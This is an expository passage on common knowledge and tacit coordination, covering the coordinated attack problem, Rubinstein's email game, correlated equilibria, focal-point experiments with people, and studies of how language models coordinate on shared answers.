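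Both children could see mud before their father spoke, so he told them something they already knew. But neither knew that the other knew it, since each thought her own forehead might be clean. If he had told each of them in secret, they would have kept answering no forever. The public announcement helped because each child saw the other hear it.

Messages that might not arrive can't do this. In the *coordinated attack problem*, two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

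General A sends a message proposing dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B now doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A must confirm that, and so on. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of deliveries is enough:

1. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack.
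2. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it hadn't.
3. Because the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must then attack even without the last message.
4. So one fewer message would have been enough, which contradicts step 1.
5. The number can't be zero either, because B would never have heard of the attack.

Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, but a guaranteed joint attack requires infinitely many levels. Halpern and Moses also show that common knowledge, strictly defined, is unattainable in practical computer networks, where nobody can guarantee that two machines will act at exactly the same time. Networks still function, however, and people still manage to meet for lunch. The generals' difficulty seems to come from demanding certainty. A general who would accept a 1 per cent risk of attacking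 alone might be able to act on one message.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that players who accept some risk can still fail to coordinate. His players choose the act with the best expected payoff and don't demand certainty. A version with simplified payoffs keeps the essential features of the game.

Ann and Ben can each go sailing or stay at home. Staying at home is worth 0. Sailing is worth 2 to each if the weather is good and both go, and −4 to anyone who goes in bad weather or alone. Each should sail only if the chance that the weather is good and the other goes is above 2/3. The weather is good with probability 0.49 (the probability of the better state in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*), and only Ann sees the forecast.

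If the forecast is good, Ann's computer automatically e-mails Ben's. His computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each e-mail has a small chance ε, say 1 per cent, of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player's screen shows how many e-mails their own computer has sent.

1. If Ann's screen shows 0, the weather is bad and she stays at home.
2. If Ben's screen shows 0, either the weather is bad, which had probability 0.51, or it is good and Ann's first e-mail got lost, which had probability 0.49ε. Bad weather is now about 99 per cent likely, so Ben stays at home.
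3. If Ann's screen shows 1, she knows the weather is good but has had no confirmation. Either her e-mail got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and Ben's reply got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that it was her own is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}$$

which is slightly more than half. Ben's reply could get lost only if her e-mail had first got through, so a loss at the earlier stage is a little more likely. If hers got lost, Ben's screen shows 0 and he is staying at home. Her chance of company is below 1/2, which is less than the 2/3 she needs, so she stays at home.

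4. If Ben's screen shows 1, he has received Ann's e-mail but no answer to his confirmation. By the same calculation, it is more likely than not that his confirmation got lost. In that case Ann's screen shows 1, and by step 3 she is staying at home. So he stays at home as well.
5. The same argument applies when Ann's screen shows 2, then when Ben's does, and so on through every number.

Ann and Ben never go sailing, even if their computers have exchanged a thousand e-mails and each knows that the other knows, through many levels, that the weather is good. This reasoning works only if the loss from sailing alone is greater than the gain from sailing together. If the loss were only 1, Ann would need only a 1/3 chance that Ben would sail too, and the missing confirmation in step 3 needn't keep her at home.

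The automatic confirmations are what prevent Ann and Ben from coordinating. Suppose Ann's computer sent one e-mail and no confirmations were possible. Ann could then sail whenever the weather was good, 99 per cent sure that the e-mail had reached Ben, and Ben could sail whenever he received it. Neither would have a reason to change, and on days of good weather sailing would be worth 1.94 on average to her and 1.98 to him.

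Ann and Ben could do just as well in the original game by agreeing to ignore everything after the first e-mail. But when Ann's screen shows 1, she will think Ben probably isn't coming and will want to break the agreement. Two copies using UDT1.1 could keep it, because they would rank whole policies by the beliefs they held before any e-mail was sent. Players who choose a best reply at each screen can't keep it, and the reasoning in steps 3 to 5 then extends to every later screen.

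*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when the timing of the messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and shows that they can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a forecaster e-mails Ann and Ben separately whenever the weather is good, and each e-mail has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. Anyone who receives one doesn't know that the other has too, but is 99 per cent sure of it, so both can sail. They do much better than they would after a few confirmations, even though they have fewer levels of knowledge.

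### Being nearly sure

*Common p-belief*, an idea from the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, explains the difference. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) follows them in calling an event *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, every player gives it a probability of at least *p*. Players have common *p*-belief in a fact if some *p*-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, every player gives the fact a probability of at least *p*. When *p* is close to 1, common *p*-belief is close to common knowledge but doesn't require certainty at any level.

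The event that both of the forecaster's e-mails arrive is 0.99-evident, and anyone who receives one is certain that the weather is good. So when both arrive, Ann and Ben have common 0.99-belief in good weather. In Rubinstein's game, any event that implies good weather, such as "at least ten e-mails have arrived", can have only just happened. One player then can't tell whether the exchange stopped a step earlier, and gives the event a probability of at most (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). Common *p*-belief in good weather therefore never gets above one half, however long the exchange lasts.

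Krafft and colleagues also give the level that players need. If coordinating successfully pays *a*, the safe act pays *c* and a failed attempt pays *b*, it is

$$p^* = \frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

For the sailors this is 4/6, or 2/3, which the forecaster's e-mails exceed and any number of confirmations falls short of.

People also seem to act on less than common knowledge. In 2014, the psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker had participants imagine being a butcher or a baker who could work alone for a safe profit or try to work together for a larger one. Some participants learned about the opportunity privately, some learned from a messenger that their partner had also heard about it, and some heard about it over a loudspeaker, which made it common knowledge. About 15 per cent of the first group tried to work together, compared with 50 per cent of the second and 85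 per cent of the third, according to Thomas's summary, quoted in *Common/mutual knowledge in the laboratory* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives slightly lower figures for the first two groups, about 10 per cent and just under half.

The loudspeaker made a large difference, as the theory predicts. But half of the participants who heard from the messenger still took the risk, so people don't always need common knowledge before they try to coordinate. Krafft and colleagues fitted four models to these data. In the best-fitting model, people try to coordinate with a probability equal to the highest common *p*-belief they perceive. This doesn't maximize their expected payoff, because to do that they would have to try every time that belief was above the threshold and never when it was below.

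*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 participants, who played a game in which the riskier act was safe only if a certain fact was common knowledge, which it could never be. Players with only a few levels of shared knowledge acted as though the fact were common knowledge, and said they were about as certain of their choices as if it were. They paid heavy penalties when their choices failed to match. Some may have confused the two kinds of knowledge, while others may have expected their partners to confuse them. It can be reasonable to take the risk if your partner will take it anyway, but on average these players earned less than they would have if they had distinguished shared knowledge from common knowledge.

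A finite mind can't run through infinitely many levels of belief, so people must recognize common knowledge in some other way. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) suggests that people mostly do so by noticing that an event is public. In one of its two studies, 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards who both see a student spill coffee. The participants then considered an unreadable sentence with 18 levels of "she knows that he knows". When the guards had watched the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants agreed that such beliefs were justified at any depth. When neither guard could see the other, 17.5 per cent still agreed, although the beliefs were not justified in that case.

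Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. When De Freitas and Pinker designed that study, they credited a character with one level of belief too many, which left a gap in the design until Huang noticed. In ordinary life, the habit of treating an openly witnessed event as known to everyone probably helps people more than it harms them, and it spares them the sailors' calculations.

### A signal that nobody sends

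Two players can coordinate without talking if both see the same event. In Dai's game, the players must choose differently, and the one who plays D gets 5 while the other gets 4. Identical players without a shared event can expect at most 2.25 each. If both see a coin land and take heads to mean that Ann plays D and tails to mean that Ben does, they always choose differently and each expects 4.5.

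This is one of Aumann's *correlated equilibria*. A device draws a combination of acts at random and gives each player a signal pointing to their part in it, and nobody would gain by ignoring their signal while the others followed theirs. So for any act *a* that a player's signal might indicate, and any alternative *b*,

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(a,s) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(b,s)$$

where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that the other player's signal indicates *s*, given that this player's indicates *a*. The same probabilities appear on both sides because disobeying a signal doesn't change what the other player has seen.

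At a traffic light, Ann's stopping is almost perfectly correlated with Ben's driving on, but neither driver has any choice influence over the other. If Ann ran her red light, Ben would still go on his green. Evidential and causal decision theorists can agree on this, because once Ann has seen the light, she learns nothing more about what Ben will do from her own decision. So two people can coordinate perfectly through correlated choices without influencing each other, as long as they share a signal and agree on what it means.

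Private signals sometimes work better than public ones. Suppose that in Chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 6 each, and two who both drive straight crash and get nothing. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with equal chance, and privately tells each driver their own part. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to do either, so swerving is worth 4 on average and going straight 3.5. Both obey, and each gets 5 on average, compared with 4.5 if they tossed a public coin to decide who swerves.

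This works only because the instructions are secret. If both drivers knew they were both supposed to swerve, each would want to drive straight. Common knowledge helps players who want the same thing, but it can keep them from a good outcome when their interests partly conflict.

### Talking to an exact copy

Communication may seem to add nothing for two exact copies, since each can predict what the other will say by asking what it would say itself. The copies don't need to talk to name the same side of a coin, and talking doesn't help them name different sides. Computer scientists who study networks of identical machines know this problem well. The copies start in the same state, so they send and receive the same message, which leaves them in the same state again. They therefore name the same side however many messages they exchange.

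Talking does help if each copy can toss her own coin and the two coins land independently. Each tosses hers *n* times, writes the results as a binary number, and sends it to the other. The copy with the smaller number says "heads" and the other says "tails". If the numbers match, each tosses once more and says whatever comes up. They fail only if both the numbers and the final tosses match.

| | No messages | Messages |
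|---|---|---|
| **No independent coins** | Never win | Never win |
| **Independent coins** | Win half the time | Win with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ |

With ten tosses each, the copies fail about once in 2,000 games. The coins make the copies different, and the messages let each one learn how she differs from the other. Both copies run the same program throughout, including the rule that the copy with the smaller number says "heads".

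Computer scientists call this kind of task *symmetry breaking* and distinguish it from *agreement*, in which all the machines must settle on the same value. Differences in position or timing can take the place of the coins. If three identical machines are in a row and each can contact only its neighbours, the middle one can detect that it has two neighbours and take charge. Two machines might also use timing, if one's message happens to arrive before the other has sent its own.

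Being able to talk and toss coins would not be enough for the twenty players in Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma to coordinate. They could each draw a random 20-bit number, announce it, and let whoever had the highest send the telegram. If everyone is honest, the chance of any two numbers matching is less than 0.02 per cent, so someone would almost certainly win the billion dollars, compared with 37.7 per cent of the time when they roll dice in silence. But each player wants to win, so each has a reason to announce the highest possible number whatever she drew. If all twenty reason alike, they all announce that number, and they still can't tell who should send the telegram. They would need numbers that a player can't make up, such as draws from an urn in front of everyone.

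## How people and machines coordinate in silence

People who can't exchange messages still choose the same answer far more often than they would by chance. Schelling found this with informal questions, and later researchers confirmed it with paid participants. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who simply gave an answer with people who tried to give the same answer as a partner. One of their prompts, quoted in Geurts (2015), was "Name any flower".

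When people tried to name the same whole number as a partner, they most often said 1. But *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) reports that people free to name any number most often chose a different one. So the players who said 1 weren't just naming whatever number came to mind. They also weren't expecting their partner to do that, or they would have named the more common number.

In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, under three instructions. Under "pick", people just chose an option. Under "guess", they guessed what a random partner would choose, and under "coordinate", they tried to choose the same option as their partner. If *m*ⱼ of *N* people choose option *j*, and there are *k* options, their score is

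$$k \sum_j \frac{m_j\,(m_j-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The sum is the chance that two people picked at random gave the same answer. Random choices score 1 on average, and a group that agrees completely scores *k*.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) includes a question in which people chose one of five prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. They scored 1.46 when told to "pick", 3.58 for "guess" and 4.33 for "coordinate", as multiples of the 20 per cent match rate expected from random choice. Two people therefore matched 29 per cent of the time when they picked and 87 per cent of the time when they tried to match, mostly on money.

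Across all questions, average scores in Nottingham were 1.20 for "pick", 1.98 for "guess" and 2.18 for "coordinate". In Amsterdam they were 1.12, 1.27 and 1.85. Guessing what a partner would choose worked almost as well as trying to match in Nottingham, but much worse in Amsterdam. Bardsley's two experiments favoured different theories, one team reasoning and the other cognitive hierarchies, so people may coordinate in more than one way.

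### When the payoffs get in the way

Labels work less well when the players prefer different matches. Suppose Ann gets 5.10 if both choose X and 5 if both choose Y, while Ben gets the reverse. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that payoff differences as small as 2 per cent could make people in two-option games match less often than if they had chosen at random.

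To do worse than chance, the two players have to lean in opposite directions. If Ann chooses X with probability *a* and Ben with probability *b*, they match with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(b-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Two people choosing independently between X and Y match less than half the time only if one is more likely to choose X and the other is more likely to choose Y. If their favourites differ and each chooses their own 70 per cent of the time, they match 42 per cent of the time. They match equally often if each chooses the other's favourite 70 per cent of the time. Crawford and colleagues suggested that people use labels only to break ties between payoffs. If so, a 10-cent difference in payoffs is enough to make Ann ignore a label she would otherwise have followed.

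Players with identical interests can also fail to coordinate, especially in large groups. In a *minimum-effort game*, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Suppose each person chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and gets twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. Each gets 7 if all choose 7, but only 1 if all choose 1. Every level is an equilibrium when everyone chooses it, because a person who alone goes up one level loses 1 and gains nothing, while a person who alone goes down one level saves 1 and loses 2.

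John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil reported in 1990 that groups playing a game of this kind gradually moved to the worst equilibrium, although everyone knew the payoffs. The payoffs themselves help explain why. Suppose a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to do the same. Choosing 7 gives her 7 if all the others choose it and −5 if even one doesn't, so she needs more than a 50 per cent chance that they all will. With one partner, that is just the chance that the partner chooses 7, but with 14 others who decide independently, each must be more than 95 per cent likely to choose it. And once she sees that the lowest effort in the last round was 4, she has little reason to exceed that in the next.

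Crawford's players miscoordinated, while Van Huyck's groups ended in an inferior equilibrium. Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2022) show in *The Value of a Coordination Game* that an attempt to move players out of an inferior equilibrium can cause them to miscoordinate. In their model, a subsidy for investing can leave both players worse off if nobody invested before and the subsidy persuades only some people to start. The players can then no longer be sure of making the same choice, and a person who invests alone may lose more than the subsidy is worth.

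Pairs coordinate better than large groups. In *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) cite results in which more than 96 per cent of players chose High in Hi-Lo and 79 per cent hunted stag in a stag hunt. But only 35 per cent of Charness's players in Barcelona chose stag without messages.

With Aumann's payoffs, hunting stag is a best reply only if the other player is at least 7/8 (87.5 per cent) likely to hunt stag too. If people hunt stag 79 per cent of the time in a game with those payoffs, they are either overestimating each other or not looking for a best reply.

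### Treating your own choice as evidence

Psychologists have their own version of evidential reasoning, which they call *social projection*. The theory is that people expect members of their own group to act as they do themselves. Robyn Dawes gave it a mathematical basis. Suppose Ann knows nothing about how people play Hi-Lo, so she treats every possible proportion *p* of High-choosers as equally likely. If she then chooses High, her own choice is a sample of one, and the probability that Ben also chooses High becomes

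$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

By the same reasoning, she should give Low a probability of 2/3 if she chooses Low. Choosing High is then worth 4/3 to her and choosing Low is worth 2/3, so she should choose High.

Dawes's calculation can explain why people choose High, but it gives a probability of only 2/3. That is below EDT's thresholds of 3/4 for cooperating in Ann's prisoner's dilemma and 4/5 for hunting stag, so players who relied on the calculation alone would defect and hunt hare.

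Colman and colleagues have two objections to the theory. First, real players have met similar situations before, so their own choice adds little to what they already know about other people. Second, Ann's expectation can't explain her choice if she forms it only after choosing. She could instead imagine choosing each option and ask what Ben would probably do in each case, as an evidential decision theorist would. Colman and colleagues reply that an option she has merely considered may not be evidence of anything, but an evidential decision theorist considers only what the option *would* indicate if she chose it.

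They didn't test social projection. It applies only to symmetric games, where the same act means the same thing for both players, and in those games it predicts the same choices as rival theories.

### Three ways of reasoning about one grid

To test the other theories, Colman and colleagues needed games in which those theories predict different choices. The first was cognitive hierarchy theory, in the version where level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best reply to level 0, and level-2 players choose the best reply to a mixture of both. The second was team reasoning.

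The third was *strong Stackelberg reasoning*, named after an economist who studied markets with a leader and a follower. A player who reasons this way acts as if her partner could foresee her choice and would make the best reply to it. In Hi-Lo, she compares High answered by High with Low answered by Low, and chooses High. This closely resembles Whiff's argument that Poof will push if Whiff does, which Regan rejected because Poof can't see what Whiff is doing. Regan's objection doesn't refute Colman and colleagues, because they claim only that people choose *as if* they believed their partners could foresee their choices.

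The first experiment had 68 participants at the University of Leicester, who each played 12 games once without learning the results. Here are the participant's own payoffs in one of them:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **C** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The partner's payoffs were different. They included 3 if both chose A and 5 if both chose C.

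- Against a random partner, A is worth 4/3 on average, B is worth 2 and C is worth 5/3, so a level-1 player chooses B. A level-2 player expects her partner to choose C and also chooses B.
- The partner's best reply to each option is the option with the same letter, so a Stackelberg reasoner compares 3, 2 and 2 and chooses A.
- The highest total is 7, when both choose C, so a team reasoner chooses C.

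Twenty-eight participants chose B, 25 chose A and 15 chose C, which isn't significantly different from an even split. Most of the other games gave clearer results, and a second experiment with 59 new participants gave much the same picture. These are the estimated shares of choices that fit each kind of reasoning across the two experiments:

| Reasoning | Games with three options | Games with four options |
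|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 37–46% | 46–50% |
| Strong Stackelberg | 31–36% | 17–19% |
| Team | 13–20% | 26–27% |

Level-2 reasoning fitted only about a tenth of the choices in the first experiment. Colman and colleagues concluded that level-1, Stackelberg and team reasoning each explain part of how people coordinate. Most participants said they had used more than one kind of reason in the same game.

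The level-1 figure may be too high, because players whose only aim was to avoid the worst payoff would make the level-1 choice almost half the time. Participants in the first experiment rated avoiding the worst payoff as the most influential reason for their choices.

The team reasoning figure may be too low for a different reason. In the game above, the supposed team choice gives the participant 2 and her partner 5, although they could have had 3 each. Someone could ask "what should we do?", sensibly answer that both should choose A, and not be counted as a team reasoner. The players in these games also had partly conflicting interests, so the results are weak evidence of how people reason in Hi-Lo, where the players' interests coincide.

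### A game that punishes a mismatch

Results from Hi-Lo can't distinguish team reasoning from replying to a partner one expects to choose at random, since both lead to High. The same is true of games in which one option merely looks different. When people can match on any of three options worth 10 or on a single option worth 9, they most often choose the 9, much as Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents choose the odd lever. A team reasoner chooses the 9 because there is only one of it. Someone who thinks of the options as "some 10" and "the 9", and expects her partner to be equally likely to go for either, also chooses the 9.

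Bardsley and Ule therefore tested a game that the economist Herbert Gintis had proposed. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they match, each wins that amount, and if they don't, each loses the larger of the two numbers. The best joint plan is clearly for both to choose 10. Against a partner who chooses at random, a player who chooses *k* expects

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(k - k(k-1) - \sum_{j=k+1}^{10} j\right) = \frac{-k^2 + 5k - 110}{20}$$

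The first term is what she wins from a match. The second is what she loses to the *k* − 1 smaller numbers, and the sum is what she loses to the larger ones. Every choice loses money on average, but 2 and 3 lose the least, at 5.2 units each, while 10 loses 8. Higher levels of the cognitive hierarchy also choose 2 or 3.

The 44 participants in Amsterdam played two versions of the game. In one, both players chose freely. In the other, a computer chose one player's number at random, and the other player knew this. A real person still won or lost money on the computer's choice, so the participant's number affected somebody else's earnings in both versions.

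When both players chose freely, 28 of the 44 chose 10 and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When the computer chose at random for the partner, only 6 chose 10, so people weren't treating each other as random. They also played poorly against a random partner, since their most common choice was 1, which is always a slightly worse bet than 2.

Ten might simply be a salient number, so Bardsley and Ule ran a second experiment in which the best number to match on was 7, 8 or 5. They also made the number harder to find, hoping that people would doubt their partners and play safe. In the hardest version, the only number that paid more than 4 for a match was the solution to 9ˣ = 59,049. This time, participants also played against a computer that they knew would choose the best number for the pair.

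| Best joint number | Players | Chose it with a free partner | Chose it with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 14 | 17 |
| 8 | 28 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 15 |

About half the players chose the best number when their partner was free to choose. Hardly any more did so when they knew the computer would choose it, so many of the others had probably failed to find the number, and the result may understate the support for team reasoning. Of those who chose it with the computer, 83 per cent also chose it with a free partner, so doubts about the partner's arithmetic played only a small part. Players who changed their number tended to choose a lower one with a free partner, which suggests some caution.

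These results are good evidence against the idea that people coordinate by replying to random choices, but weaker evidence for team reasoning, because several other kinds of reasoning also lead to 10. A Stackelberg reasoner would choose it, and so would an evidential reasoner who was confident enough of a match. An ordinary best-reply reasoner would also choose it if she correctly predicted the other players. Because 28 of the 44 players chose 10, choosing it won about 2.7 units on average, while choosing any other number lost money.

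### Giving the same questions to language models

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. Their main analysis used seven models that anyone can download: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss. The table shows the average scores for people and for two of these families under the same three instructions. A model's partner was another language model.

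| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam: pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam: guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam: coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham: pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham: guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| **Nottingham: coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match each other about as well as people do, or better, but they match nearly as often when they have no reason to. Trying to match raised the people's score in Nottingham by 0.98 and Qwen's by only 0.15. This suggests that the models match mostly because they have similar habits, whereas people give varied answers until they have a reason to agree. On the question about prizes, the models matched slightly more often under "pick" (2.8) than under "coordinate" (2.71).

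Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families, and in Nottingham people did better than the mixed models. This fits Hayler and colleagues' finding that Claude and Gemini each reliably chose a different focal point in the same game.

The models often failed because their choices depended on details that most people wouldn't notice. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever option came first. If two players see the same five options in separately shuffled orders and both choose the first, they will match only one time in five, for the same reason that two exact copies fail to coordinate when their labels are swapped.

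More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two OpenAI models, often produced a long argument and then chose the first option anyway. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

Those instructions helped overall. On a question about times of the week, they led the models to choose Saturday night almost every time, as people do. When a different prompt told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only Canadian option, and scored higher than people did under "pick" and "guess". But this wouldn't help a model coordinate with a human partner, who would probably choose Florida.

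How well models coordinate with each other is a poor guide to how well they will coordinate with people. Aharon and colleagues scored mixed groups of people and GPT-oss-120B. Under the "coordinate" instruction, mixed groups scored 0.87 lower than all-human groups in Nottingham and 0.54 lower in Amsterdam. With instructions to think like a local, the gaps shrank to 0.49 in Nottingham and 0.09 in Amsterdam.

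They also tested models on the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each have a square on a board that also holds several discs. Without communicating, they each decide who should get each disc. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Any way of dividing the discs is an equilibrium if both players choose it, so a game with five discs has 32 equilibria.

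An obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearer player. In an earlier experiment with 93 students, pairs of people earned a combined 51.5 points. When one player followed the rule and the other's choices came from those students' data, the total was 65.6. When a language model replaced the rule, the total was 60.8. Two players who each claimed every disc would lose 41.6. So a shared cue such as position can still help players whose interests partly conflict, which counts against the idea that people use such cues only to break ties.

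The larger GPT-oss model was also a better partner than the smaller one. The human player averaged 32.0 with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller one, while both models averaged about 28.5.

In a third test, models looked at maps of places where hikers had gone missing and predicted where searchers had found the hikers. Prompts about salient features reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres in the 36 cases where another model judged that the hiker had ended up near such a feature. Across all 65 cases, the prompts made little difference. This is a useful test of prediction but not really of coordination, since there is no evidence that the hikers were trying to guess where anyone would look.

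### Correlated choices or a shared convention?

Suppose two people both answer "Saturday night". Each may have thought that someone who reasons like her would reach the same answer she did, which would be a case of correlated decisions. Or each may have known that people tend to say Saturday night, which would be a shared convention. None of these experiments can distinguish the two explanations. Models from the same family raise the same problem, because both their internal workings and their training data are similar.

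The model used by Kets and colleagues shows how easily the two can be confused. Each player starts with an impulse to choose one option, takes it as a sign that the other player has the same impulse, and then looks for the best reply. The players' choices are correlated, and each learns about her partner by looking at herself. But like Scott Buresh in Hofstadter's trial, she treats only her impulse as evidence, not her final decision.

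An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing how closely the players' decisions are linked while keeping the convention the same. Hi-Lo would work, with invented words as labels and a convention that favours the *worse* option. Each run of a language model would learn that 80 per cent of earlier runs had chosen Low. It would then have one of two partners:

- In the *recorded* version, the partner's answer comes at random from those earlier runs.
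- In the *copy* version, the partner is a second run of the same model with the same instructions and the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Both runs are then certain to give the same answer.

| Player | Recorded partner | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the convention | Low | Low |
| Treats its decision as evidence | Low | High |
| Always does its part in the best joint plan | High | High |

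With a recorded partner, High is worth 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and Low is worth 0.8, so even an evidential reasoner should choose Low. With a copy, High is worth 2 to an evidential reasoner and Low is worth 1, so it should choose High. A player who follows the convention expects the copy to follow it too, and chooses Low with either partner.

A best-reply reasoner might still choose High when paired with a copy of itself if it expected the copy to ignore the convention. The experimenters could check this by asking each run, before it chose, how likely its partner was to choose Low. If a run answered 80 per cent and then chose High, its choice would not be a best reply to its stated belief.

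Bacharach's circumspect team reasoners would be harder to identify because they would make the same choices as evidential reasoners. Two copies will either both reason for the team, with probability ω, or both choose Low. The instruction "High" then has an expected payoff of 2ω + (1 − ω), or 1 + ω, which beats the 1 from "Low" whenever ω is above zero. With a recorded partner and a low ω, "Low" is the better instruction. To tell the two kinds of reasoner apart, the experimenters could add a prisoner's dilemma in which the player already knows that its partner has cooperated, since only the team reasoner would then cooperate.

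The experiment would be less conclusive with people, because nobody has an exact copy. Experimenters could pair people who had given the same answers in nine of ten earlier games and tell them so. But those answers might have matched because both people knew the same conventions, and once told, each could reasonably expect the other to follow them again.
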